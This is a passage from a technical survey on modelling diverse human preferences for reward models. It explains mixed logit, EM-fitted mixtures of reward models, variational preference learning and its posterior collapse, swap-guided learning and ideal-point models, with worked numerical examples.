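| Short, short | 95% | 86% |
| Short, long | 20% | 26% |

After one short choice, the middle column is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69. In mixture models, this number is called the annotator's responsibility for that type. Because most of the population prefers long answers, one short choice justifies less confidence that the annotator prefers short ones than it would in an evenly divided population.

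Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested how quickly estimates of a customer's tastes improve as more choices are observed. They simulated customers with two unknown coefficients, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the population. Guessing the population mean for everyone gave an average error of 0.8. One observed choice among three options cut this to 0.72, ten choices to about 0.45 and fifty to about 0.25. These figures are a best case, because the simulation used the true population distribution.

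They then studied 361 real households choosing between electricity suppliers. Each household made 8 to 12 choices among four offers. The average household wanted a discount of about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of contract. But the estimated distribution implies that about 29% of households prefer longer contracts, including, judging by his choices, the first customer in the data.

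To test their predictions, Revelt and Train held back each household's last choice. The average predicted probability of the supplier that the household actually chose was 0.35 using the population distribution alone, and 0.50 when they also used the household's earlier choices. The prediction improved for 260 households and got worse for 101, perhaps because the last choice sometimes involved trade-offs that the earlier ones had not tested.

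### What carries over to reward models

The mathematics applies almost unchanged to reward models. Li and colleagues describe a reward model as a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' feature vectors, and letting its coefficients vary across annotators gives a mixed logit. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) makes the same connection and uses a theorem by Fox and colleagues on when choices determine the taste distribution. Normally distributed coefficients also satisfy the symmetry assumption in *The Sign Estimator*.

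*MixDPO* (2026) borrows less. It replaces the fixed β of direct preference optimization, which sets how strongly reward differences affect choices, with a random one. If β is always positive, people can differ in how strongly they prefer a response but not in which one they prefer, so the model can't represent the two types in the sleep example.

Repeated choices from each person also help in fitting reward models, and the median annotator in both PRISM and Community Alignment supplied more comparisons than Revelt and Train's households did. But those households chose between offers with a handful of known attributes. A reward model may compute 4,096 unnamed features of each response, and training can change the features while it fits the coefficients. A normal distribution over 4,096 coefficients has about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances. With so many features, the rule about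 having enough attributes is easy to satisfy, but there is too little data to estimate all the parameters. Developers therefore have to simplify the model, either by assuming a few types of annotator or by giving each person a short latent vector.

Survey designers also control what people choose between. They can offer an expensive, inefficient refrigerator to separate the effect of price from that of efficiency. Sampling responses from a language model doesn't give this control. If longer responses are usually also more thorough, a taste for length will be hard to distinguish from a taste for thoroughness.

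Finally, the responses in chatbot comparisons have no prices. Revelt and Train could express every customer's tastes in dollars, but only by assuming that a dollar matters equally to all of them. A developer with several reward functions has no such unit for weighing one group's gain against another's loss.

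## Discrete types: mixtures of reward models fitted by expectation-maximization

The mixture approach makes up for the shortage of data from each annotator by assuming that a population has only a few preference patterns, so that everyone who shares a pattern helps to estimate its reward function. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single reward function is biased when people differ, while a separate one for each person is too sensitive to noise in that person's data. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise presents clusters of users as the compromise.

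Researchers who fit the same kind of model mean different things by a type. Chakraborty and colleagues regard types as natural subgroups of the population, which arise from differences in race, age, gender and culture. Chidambaram and colleagues think preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, and they use types to approximate it.

### The mixture likelihood

Number the annotators i = 1, …, n and the types k = 1, …, K. If annotator i belongs to type k, the probability of all of that annotator's choices is

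Lᵢₖ = Πⱼ σ(rₖ(xᵢⱼ, chosen) − rₖ(xᵢⱼ, rejected)),

where j runs over the annotator's comparisons. Nobody observes the types, so the likelihood averages over them, weighting each by its population share wₖ. The log-likelihood of the whole dataset is

Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ Lᵢₖ.

This is the latent class logit from economics, with a reward function in place of a short list of coefficients. Each annotator keeps one type across all their choices. Fang and colleagues give the version in which every comparison draws its type afresh, and remark that such mixtures are notoriously difficult to analyse. (The MiCRo model uses a mixture at that level to represent labelling criteria instead of people.)

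Statisticians fitted mixtures of this sort long before anyone trained a reward model. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and colleagues (1999) with fitting Bradley-Terry models with hidden classes by expectation-maximization (EM). Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *Exploring Voting Blocs Within the Irish Electorate*, applied a mixture of ranking models to Irish elections and found blocs that differed by party and ideology. In their model, each bloc has a score for each candidate, and all voters in a constituency rank the same list of candidates. A reward model, however, has to score new responses, and two annotators may have no prompt in common, so a developer has to group annotators by whether the same reward function predicts their choices, not just by whether their answers match.

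### Deriving the two steps

If a developer knew every annotator's type, they could sort the annotators by type and fit K ordinary reward models. They could also use Bayes' rule to work out each annotator's probable type if they knew the reward functions and the share of annotators of each type. EM starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

The E-step computes the responsibility of each type for each annotator:

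γᵢₖ = wₖ Lᵢₖ / Σₗ wₗ Lᵢₗ.

The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and updates everything else:

rₖ ← the reward function that maximises Σᵢ γᵢₖ ln Lᵢₖ,

wₖ ← (1/n) Σᵢ γᵢₖ.

To see where these formulas come from, take any weights γᵢₖ that add up to one for each annotator. Because the logarithm is a concave function,

ln Σₖ wₖ Lᵢₖ ≥ Σₖ γᵢₖ ln(wₖ Lᵢₖ / γᵢₖ).

The difference between the two sides is the KL divergence between the weights and the true responsibilities under the current model. The E-step sets the weights equal to those responsibilities, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then maximizes the right side. Since ln(wₖ Lᵢₖ) = ln wₖ + ln Lᵢₖ, this maximization splits into separate problems for the rewards and the shares.

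Each type's rewards maximise an ordinary Bradley-Terry log-likelihood in which each of annotator i's comparisons has weight γᵢₖ. The shares wₖ maximise Σₖ Nₖ ln wₖ subject to adding up to one, where Nₖ is the sum of type k's responsibilities. At the maximum, Nₖ / wₖ is the same for every type, so wₖ = Nₖ / n.

The right side equalled the log-likelihood before the M-step and has since gone up, so the log-likelihood can't have gone down. The argument also works if the M-step improves the reward functions without reaching the maximum, which matters because a developer who trains a large model for one pass over the data won't reach it.

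### A worked example

Suppose that type A has a share of 0.8 and type B a share of 0.2. An annotator has made three choices, to which the current reward functions give these probabilities:

| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under type A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Under type B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.336 |

The responsibility of type B is

0.2 × 0.336 / (0.2 × 0.336 + 0.8 × 0.06) ≈ 0.58.

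The choices are 5.6 times as probable under B, but B is only a quarter as common as A, so the odds in favour of B are 1.4 to 1. If the annotator makes three more choices with the same probabilities, the odds go up by another factor of 5.6 and the responsibility rises to about 0.89. After twelve such choices it is above 0.99.

The next M-step weights this annotator's comparisons by 0.58 when fitting B's reward function and by 0.42 when fitting A's. If every annotator had the same three-choice record, B's share would rise from 0.2 to 0.58 in one round.

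Multiplying the probabilities assumes that an annotator's choices are independent once the type is known. If people of the same type also differ among themselves, the responsibilities will be too close to 0 or 1. The median annotator in Community Alignment made enough comparisons for one type's responsibility to be nearly 1 even when no type describes that person well.

### Hard assignments in MaxMin-RLHF

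Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm starts with one pretrained reward model per type. In each round, it computes Lᵢₖ for every annotator, assigns each annotator entirely to the type with the highest value, and retrains each reward model only on data from the annotators assigned to its type. It repeats these steps until it meets a convergence criterion.

The algorithm doesn't use the shares wₖ. In the worked example, it assigns the annotator entirely to B. It would do so even after the first choice alone, when B's responsibility is only 0.30 and A is the better guess. The algorithm therefore assigns too many annotators with ambiguous choices to small types. The error shrinks as annotators supply more comparisons, because the evidence accumulates while the effect of the shares stays the same.

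With hard assignment, no round can lower Σᵢ ln maxₖ Lᵢₖ, the log-likelihood with every annotator in their best-fitting type, provided that retraining fits each model at least as well as before. But types that don't exist can raise this objective. Suppose all annotators are identical and each chooses between long and short answers three times by tossing a coin. If the algorithm sorts them by the length they chose more often, one group will have chosen long answers 75% of the time and the other 25%. The next round leaves everyone in place, so the algorithm stops with two opposite types. Soft EM, started from the same two types, moves them to 68% and 32% in one round and then slowly towards 50%.

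Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on the two groups of GPT-4 annotators from their pooled-model experiment, listed as P1 below, and on two further pairs with other instructions:

| Pair | One group prefers | The other group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Answers that an elementary school student can easily understand | Answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand |
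| P2 | Concise answers | Very informative answers with all the background |
| P3 | Friendly, funny answers | Unfriendly answers |

Each group had 30 annotators for training and 10 for testing, so each pair of groups had 60 training annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues trained two reward models based on Tulu2-7B, an open language model. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had put all 60 annotators in the right group, and the researchers report similar results for all three pairs.

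The test shows that the procedure can find types when they exist and differ sharply. But it was an easy case, because the groups followed nearly opposite instructions and the researchers gave the algorithm the number of groups. The groups were also the same size, so ignoring the shares did no harm.

*The Sign Estimator* tests the same algorithm on a harder problem, because its simulated people differed by only about ten percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer a given response. Such small differences are hard to detect from only five comparisons. If two equally common types choose long answers 55% and 45% of the time, an annotator who chooses the long answer all five times has only a 73% probability of belonging to the first type, but hard assignment assigns them to it as if this were certain.

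### Soft assignments in EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO algorithm keeps the soft responsibilities but uses no separate reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can recover a reward from a policy, so EM-DPO trains a policy πₖ for each type. The probability pₖ of a choice under that type is σ(β × gap), as in the usual DPO loss, where the gap is the log ratio ln(πₖ / π₀) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

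The E-step multiplies these probabilities over an annotator's comparisons and combines them with the shares, exactly as in the worked example. The M-step sets each share to the average responsibility and trains each policy to minimise

−Σᵢ γᵢₖ Σⱼ ln pₖ(choice j of annotator i).

This is the ordinary DPO loss with a weight on each annotator. The method can also use choices among three or more responses, which Chidambaram and colleagues argue are necessary to identify the types when each person makes only one choice.

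The published pseudocode leaves β out of the choice probability, although the derivation in the appendix includes it. A gap of 2 between the two log ratios gives a choice probability of 55% with β at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, but 88% without β. A programmer who followed the pseudocode literally would therefore get responsibilities much closer to 0 or 1 from the same policies.

Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that annotators of every type are equally likely to see any prompt, so the probability of the prompt cancels out of the E-step. This assumption is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts at random, but less so for PRISM, whose participants held their own conversations with the models. Someone who asks how to pray reveals something about their preferences, and the E-step doesn't use that information.

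The result is K policies, one for each type. A developer who knows enough about a user can give them the policy for their type. For other users, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that limits the largest regret of any type.

### Between hard and soft

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue that both hard and soft assignments have drawbacks. With hard assignments, a type that temporarily has few members gets a reward function fitted to a small and possibly unrepresentative set of labels, which distorts the next round of assignments. Fully soft assignments can blur the boundaries between types. Their method, PREC, assigns each user to the type with the highest responsibility, but also uses that user's labels, with a small weight ν, when fitting the other types' reward functions.

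| | MaxMin-RLHF | EM-DPO | PREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for each type | Reward model | Policy | Small reward network on a shared encoder |
| Shares of the types | Ignored | Updated every round | Fixed in advance |
| Weight of the example annotator for type A | 0 | 0.42 | ν |
| Weight of the example annotator for type B | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues prove that, with the shares fixed, their steps never lower a restricted version of the bound used to derive EM. The leak is a problem for small types, though. If a type has three members among 60 users and ν is 0.05, the members contribute a total weight of 3 and everyone else contributes 2.85, so nearly half the training weight for that type's reward function comes from people outside it.

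They tested PREC on scripted users who labelled short clips of simulated robots as good or bad. Without the leak, users' average satisfaction with the resulting policies fell by between 0.008 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the robot. The largest drop was among the least satisfied 30% of users of one walking robot, whose average fell from 0.48 to 0.36. The experiment compared the leak only with hard assignments, so it doesn't show that PREC would beat ordinary soft EM.

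Kim and colleagues also compared PREC with methods that estimate each user's preferences separately and then cluster the users. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the clusters separated users by their true preferences. A score of 1 means the clusters are perfectly separated, and a score around 0 means they overlap. With five clusters and 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.54, while training a separate network for each user and clustering the results scored 0.12. Even a method given the true features behind the users' preferences scored only 0.27. This supports fitting the types and each user's assignment to a type together when each person supplies little data.

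By contrast, *Latent Preference Bandits* finds that its own two-stage method compares favourably with EM. The result may differ because the model only has to rank a fixed set of items, such as films, so it doesn't need a reward function that generalises to new ones.

### Starting points and local optima

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop well short of the best fit. The simplest way to get stuck is to start with identical types. EM-DPO's pseudocode begins with K copies of the same fine-tuned model and equal shares. Every responsibility is then 1/K, so each policy gets the same training, and only random variation in training can make the copies diverge. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the likelihood is not at a maximum.

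Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from groups found by k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into K clusters around their averages. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may converge to saddle points, and they call its stability in large language models an open question. They suggest forming the initial groups from annotators' demographics or a language model's guesses. Starting from demographics could save time, but it would make any later match between types and demographic groups less informative.

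A bad starting point can also lead to the wrong division. Suppose that annotators disagree strongly about length and, independently, less strongly about tone. The best pair of types divides them by length. But if a hard-assignment algorithm starts with two types that differ only in tone, it assigns annotators by their choices about tone alone, because both types give the same probability to every choice about length. Each new group then has the same mix of tastes in length, so the next round produces the same division.

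The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This takes little compute for a model of election ballots but a lot for a language model. It also can't help when there is too little data for the right solution to have the highest likelihood.

*The Sign Estimator* suggests that the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm may have done worse with three or five types than with two because the comparisons were spread too thinly across the types, or because the algorithm stopped at a spurious solution. The test started the algorithm from random points around the pooled reward function. Starting it from a good solution would help to tell these explanations apart, because having too few comparisons per type would still hurt its results.

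### The cost of several models

According to Chidambaram and colleagues, EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of types. Computation grows at least as fast, since EM-DPO may also need more rounds to converge when there are more types. In their experiments with the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B, one DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 processors. At that rate, training four policies one after another for five rounds takes about five hours. That is manageable for a research experiment, but the largest chatbots have many times as many parameters.

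Sharing parameters between types reduces both the cost and the shortage of data. Park and colleagues write each person's reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · ψ(x, y),

where everyone shares the function ψ, which turns a prompt and response into a short list of features, and each person has their own weights θᵢ. In a clustered version, each type has one set of weights. All annotators then help to learn ψ, and each type only has to learn a few numbers. The theoretical guarantee requires people to be diverse enough for their weights to cover every direction in the feature space. If nobody in the data cares about humour, for instance, the comparisons give no reason to learn a feature for it.

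EM-DPO can share parameters too, but the M-step then has to train all the policies together instead of one at a time. PREC goes further and freezes the shared part, an encoder trained to predict how the robot's state will change, before using any labels. It then fits a small network for each type on top. Mistakes in the labels therefore can't damage the encoder, but if the encoder discards a feature that two types disagree about, more labels can't recover it. In Kim and colleagues' tests on four robots, replacing this encoder reduced average satisfaction more than removing the leak did for every robot.

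### Types as an approximation

Chidambaram and colleagues defend discrete types because they are easier to interpret and to identify from limited data, and because researchers in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems routinely use them to approximate continuous preferences. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) also simplifies by assuming that everyone in a cluster has identical preferences, while noting that real users would only be similar.

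Kim and colleagues have a reason for using types that applies however tastes are distributed. American regulators require software validation and risk analysis for powered medical exoskeletons, and a manufacturer could hardly do this if every user had a different policy. The number of types can be the number of policies the manufacturer can check.

These are good reasons to use types to predict choices or limit the number of policies, but weaker reasons to treat each type as a group with its own claim on a shared policy, because a different starting point or value of K might divide the same people differently.

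The approximation also works badly for people who fall between types. If two equally common types choose long answers 90% and 10% of the time, an annotator with no preference might well pick the long answer in 12 of 20 choices. Each long choice multiplies the odds of the first type by nine and each short choice divides them by nine, so the final odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The model therefore assigns the annotator almost entirely to the first type and predicts a 90% chance of another long choice, when the true figure is 50%. More comparisons usually push the responsibilities closer to 0 or 1 without making the predictions more accurate, because a responsibility measures uncertainty about which type someone is and can't represent a taste halfway between two types. A third type in the middle would fix this case, but it would require another model and leave fewer annotators to train each one.

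## Inferring a user's latent preferences from a few comparisons

A modeller can place each person on a continuum instead of adding more types. Suppose z, a person's reward gap between long and short answers, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For the annotator who chose the long answer 12 times out of 20, the most probable z is about 0.4, which gives a probability of about 60% that their next choice is also long, compared with 90% under the two-type model.

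People differ in more than their taste for length, so researchers usually give each person a vector of such numbers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed the method that later work builds on or competes with. Variational preference learning (VPL) makes the reward depend on a latent vector z as well as on the prompt and response:

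P(A preferred to B | x, z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

The vector z has to affect how the model scores particular responses, because any term that depends on z alone is the same for A and B and cancels out. The equation in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) avoids the cancellation in an odd way, by adding an adjustment that depends only on z to the scores of A and B. As written, this adjustment can make a user more likely to pick whichever response comes first, but it can't represent a preference for long answers.

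### The objective

If a user has made a set of choices C, the probability of those choices is

P(C) = ∫ P(C | z) p(z) dz,

where p(z) is the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. This is the mixed logit integral with a neural network in place of a weighted sum. Simulation by random draws works for a handful of coefficients, but Poddar and colleagues used up to 1,024 dimensions in their language experiments. Almost every random draw from such a space would explain the user's choices badly, and every draw requires another pass through the reward network.

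VPL instead trains a second network, the encoder, to read the user's choices and output a normal distribution q(z | C) over the vectors that could plausibly lie behind them. The inequality behind expectation-maximization (EM) then gives

ln P(C) ≥ E[ln P(C | z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over z drawn from q. The right side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term rewards vectors that predict the user's choices, and its second term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. If q has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ in dimension j, the penalty is

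½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²),

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Training draws z as μ + σ × noise, so that gradients can pass through the draw to the encoder.

EM computes responsibilities separately for each annotator. VPL instead trains an encoder once to do this inference for any annotator, an approach called amortized inference. After a new user answers a few questions, one pass through the encoder estimates their latent vector.

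In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a weight, which I write as κ to distinguish it from the β used in policy training. The choice of κ matters a lot.

In the language experiments, each training example has several context comparisons for the encoder and a single target comparison for the reward model to predict. In the sleep example's 80/20 split, knowing an annotator's type improves the average log-likelihood of one choice by 0.25, but an encoder that identifies the type with certainty incurs an average penalty of at least 0.50. With κ at 1 and one target per example, the optimal z therefore carries no information about the user. If the same z had to predict three or more of the annotator's choices, the gain in log-likelihood would exceed the penalty.

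Poddar and colleagues set κ to 0.0001 in one language experiment and to 0 in the other. With κ at 0, nothing stops the encoder from making q arbitrarily narrow, so q's width no longer measures uncertainty about the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which re-implements VPL as a baseline, uses only the mean of q at test time.

### Reading a user's comparisons

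Eight comparisons contain sixteen responses, which would make a very long input. Poddar and colleagues therefore run each prompt and response through a pretrained language model once, keep the last token's embedding and freeze it. A small network combines each comparison's two embeddings and label into one vector. A self-attention layer, which lets the comparisons influence one another, then turns the set of vectors into the mean and standard deviation of q. The reward model scores a new response by joining the response's embedding to a draw of z and passing both through another small network.

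With larger datasets, the encoder learned well only when Poddar and colleagues repeated each target comparison four or eight times, each time paired with a different sample of the same user's other comparisons. The repetition teaches the encoder that different sets of answers can come from the same person.

VPL represents each user as a continuous vector, but its test data contained only two or four simulated users with fixed criteria, which makes them discrete types. In the Pets dataset, two users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. In UltraFeedback-P, each user follows one of four attributes scored by GPT-4, including helpfulness and honesty. VPL separated these users and predicted their choices better than a pooled model did. These results show that a continuous vector can represent discrete types, but they do not establish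 whether real tastes are continuous.

Poddar and colleagues also trained a policy that takes z as an input, though only for simulated robots. During training, they drew z from the prior and rewarded the policy according to r(·, z). The scale of the rewards varied widely with z, so users with large rewards dominated the training. They therefore replaced each state's reward with the average probability that the user prefers that state to others in the data. This average is a Borda count for one user and always lies between 0 and 1. It makes training more stable, but it has the same weaknesses as the Borda count in pooled training.

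### Choosing what to ask

A comparison reveals nothing about a user if all users answer it the same way. In Pets, the two users disagree on only one of the six possible comparisons between animals, dogs against cats. Four comparisons drawn at random would leave it out 48% of the time, so Poddar and colleagues filled the contexts with dog-and-cat comparisons.

When nobody knows in advance which questions are informative, VPL can use the encoder to find them. The algorithm samples many candidate sets of two to eight questions and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set, from 4 patterns for two questions to 256 for eight. It keeps the set whose answers have the highest mutual information with z, meaning the set expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most. This selection happens once, after training, and every new user then gets the same questions.

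In the simulated control tasks, policies needed about half as many queries to reach the same performance as they did with random selection. But the calculation treats all patterns of answers as equally likely. If everyone answers a question the same way, the calculation still gives half the weight to an answer that nobody gives, and the encoder's response to that answer could make the question look more useful than it is.

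### Posterior collapse

A VPL model can train without obvious errors and still learn nothing about individual users. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder often gave every user nearly the same distribution, so VPL became a pooled reward model. This problem, called posterior collapse, is well known in other models with the same kind of encoder.

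Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Comparisons of long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward network learns not to use it. The reward network also receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without information about the annotator. Once the reward network stops using z, the encoder gets no useful gradient from the prediction term, and the penalty pulls q back to the prior.

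The difference between datasets fits the second explanation. For their two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, Poddar and colleagues kept only comparisons on which the users disagreed, so a model that ignored z could do no better than chance. In Kim and Kim's version, a pooled model predicts about 62% of choices, so the reward network can beat chance without using z.

Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably across users. The table gives the percentage of active units for reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, using either VPL or SPL, Kim and Kim's own method.

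| Penalty weight κ | VPL, two types | SPL, two types | VPL, four types | SPL, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 94% |
| 0.000003 | 91% | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| 0.00003 | 91% | 90% | 0% | 86% |

With two user types, VPL collapsed only at the lowest penalty weight κ, so an excessive penalty can't be the whole explanation for collapse, even though lowering κ is the obvious remedy. A high share of active units also doesn't guarantee that the latent variable z is useful. With 91% of its units active, VPL still predicted choices no better than a pooled model, so z varied between users without improving the reward network's predictions.

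Kim and Kim's swap test checks more directly whether the encoder responds to a user's choices. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons, then feed the result to the encoder as if it came from a second user with exactly opposite tastes. A collapsed model gives the same output for both users. In a model that had learned the Pets users' tastes, the output mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same.

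The sign changes in Pets for two reasons. The contexts contain only dog-and-cat comparisons, so swapping a dog lover's answers gives a cat lover's answers. The penalty also grows with the square of the mean, so for two equally common groups a given distance apart, it is smallest when their means are on opposite sides of zero. A model of a more varied population could separate people well without this symmetry.

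### Swap-guided preference learning

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) turns the symmetry into a training signal. Its first part is a guidance loss. If μ and ℓ are the mean and log variance for a user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the swapped user, the loss is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the means point in opposite directions and the log variances in the same direction. It puts no constraint on the length of the means, so two tiny opposite vectors satisfy it as well as two large ones.

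The second part reshapes the normal distribution q into a more flexible one. This helps when a user's few answers are compatible with two quite different tastes. The encoder produces an extra vector c for the user and c′ for the swapped user, and SPL splits them into

c_d = ½(c − c′) and c_s = ½(c + c′).

Swapping the answers reverses c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. SPL then applies two rounds of the transformation

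z ← shift(z, c_d) + scale(z, c_s) × z.

The direction of a user's preferences thus affects only the shift, and background information, such as the subject of the questions, affects only the scale.

In the third part of SPL, the reward network uses the user's vector z to compute a multiplier and an offset for each feature of the response's embedding, instead of joining z to the embedding. This lets z directly strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature's effect on the reward.

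Kim and Kim tested the parts separately on the four-type data with the 8B model. The guidance loss alone left no units active, and the transformation alone left 11% active. Combining the transformation with either of the other parts raised the active share to at least 93%. SPL added less than 2% to the training time and predicted choices better than VPL in every reported setting.

The mirror assumption is still questionable where people agree. Almost everyone prefers a correct answer to an obviously wrong one, so almost no real user has the swapped preferences. If choice probabilities flipped exactly whenever z changed sign, a user at z = 0 would choose between the two answers at random. SPL encourages this symmetry in the encoder but doesn't enforce it in the reward network, which can still learn shared preferences.

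*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, adopts the swap-guided loss and adds a correction for individual users. A shared encoder may give poor estimates for users with unusual answers, so VISTA holds the prediction network fixed and adjusts each user's mean for 100 steps to fit that person's answers. This improves the fit but is slower than amortized inference alone.

### Adapting in context

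A transformer can also read a user's comparisons and predict the next choice without computing an explicit distribution over z. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies this approach for rewards of the form θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of features and each kind of user has its own weights θ.

Their theory covers a transformer with one simplified attention layer. To estimate θ, the model averages the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features over the user's comparisons, then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix U. Sun and colleagues prove that this method can fail for some users even with unlimited data. Suppose there is one feature, and its value always differs by 1 between the two responses. The average is then tanh(θ/2), which flattens as θ grows. Recovering θ = 1 requires U = 2.16, while recovering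 θ = 4 requires U = 4.15. With U = 3, the model predicts that these users choose the response with the higher feature value 80% and 95% of the time, but the true rates are 73% and 98%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen users from binary choices is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, but the theorem doesn't support a claim that broad. In the example, a choice rate of 73% gives a θ of 1 by the log-odds formula, so θ can be calculated from the choices even though the fixed linear step fails to do it. A more capable network could learn the right formula, although it may not in practice. GPT-2 predicted 92.5% of simulated choices for users like those in its training data, but only 69.4% for a new kind of user.

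They fix this by recording how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for one option builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Choosing takes about twice as long on average with a reward gap of 1 as with a gap of 4. Dividing the average choice (coded +1 or −1) by the average response time gives exactly twice the reward gap. This removes the curve that the linear step can't undo. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy for the new kind of user rose to 87.5%.

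The proof relies on averages over many people of the same type answering the same question, so it assumes the types that a continuous model was supposed to avoid. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices, adding response times raised accuracy for new participants from 63.1% to 70.5%. But the features included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the input already contained much of the variation in taste. For chatbot responses, decision time would also depend heavily on how long the responses take to read.

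### Learning from an anonymous crowd

VPL requires data that records which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for the crowd data, though a new user still has to answer several questions. Its method, P3L, first trains an encoder on recordings of robot behaviour, without preference labels. For each comparison in the crowd data, it then subtracts the rejected behaviour's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction v and its opposite −v, since some people may like what others dislike.

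A new user's reward is a weighted sum of the directions. The weight on direction m is proportional to

exp(average over the user's answers of ln σ(vₘ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)))).

This resembles a responsibility but uses the average log-likelihood instead of the sum, so the weights don't approach 0 or 1 as answers accumulate. For the annotator who chose the long answer 12 times out of 20, if the two directions predict long choices 90% and 10% of the time, the weights are 0.61 and 0.39 and the predicted rate is 62%. But this understates firm preferences. For someone who always chose the long answer, the predicted rate would be only 85%, no matter how many questions they answered.

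The limits of anonymous comparisons still apply to P3L, because it hardly uses the crowd's labels. It applies PCA to differences between embeddings, and reversing a label reverses the sign of a difference. This affects the variation PCA measures only through the average it subtracts, which is close to zero when the crowd is evenly divided. The directions then describe how the behaviours differ, and they are useful for personalisation only if people disagree about those same differences.

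Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot tasks in which each simulated user cared about a single objective. P3L predicted new users' choices better than VPL, but VPL may have been at a disadvantage on the humanoid robot task, where its encoder received only one comparison at a time because training failed with larger contexts. Kalra and colleagues report that the encoder produced invalid numbers and call this posterior collapse, a term that usually means the encoder ignores the user. Their objection that VPL needs a fixed number of comparisons applies to the simple encoder for control tasks, but not to Poddar and colleagues' attention-based encoder, which handled between two and eight.

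Annotator identifiers still greatly improved the policies. Kalra and colleagues built a second version of P3L that uses identifiers to give similar embeddings to behaviours that the same person chose. In a kitchen task with four possible goals, the two versions predicted 78% and 72% of new users' choices after 180 questions each. But policies trained on the version with identifiers achieved the user's goal 66% of the time, against 5% for the anonymous version and 10% for VPL.

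## Ideal points: rewards as distances, from political science

In VPL, a neural network learns how a user's latent vector affects their rewards, so the vector's coordinates have no predefined meaning. Ideal-point models specify that relationship in advance by placing people and responses in the same space and making reward decrease with the distance between them. Responses differ in qualities such as length and formality, and their positions are the same for everyone. People differ only in their ideal points, the positions they most prefer.

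### From rankings to roll-call votes

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the model in 1950 for people who rank a set of options. He placed both the people and the options on one line. Folding the line at a person's ideal point gives that person's ranking, with the options nearest the fold ranked highest. Recovering the line from many people's rankings is therefore called unfolding.

If three answers are 100, 300 and 800 words long, a reader whose ideal is 250 words ranks them 300, 100, 800. Under the model, nobody can rank the 300-word answer last, because it lies between the other two, which excludes two of the six possible rankings. With four answers, the six midpoints between pairs divide the line into seven stretches, each with its own ranking, so only 7 of the 24 possible rankings remain. One person's ranking isn't enough to determine the line, because the same ranking can come from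 different lines, as Hettmansperger and Thomas (2025) point out in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*.

Political scientists had less to work with, because a roll-call vote yields only a yes or a no from each legislator. Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, wrote a legislator's utility for an outcome at distance d as

U = β exp(−ω²d² / 2) + noise.

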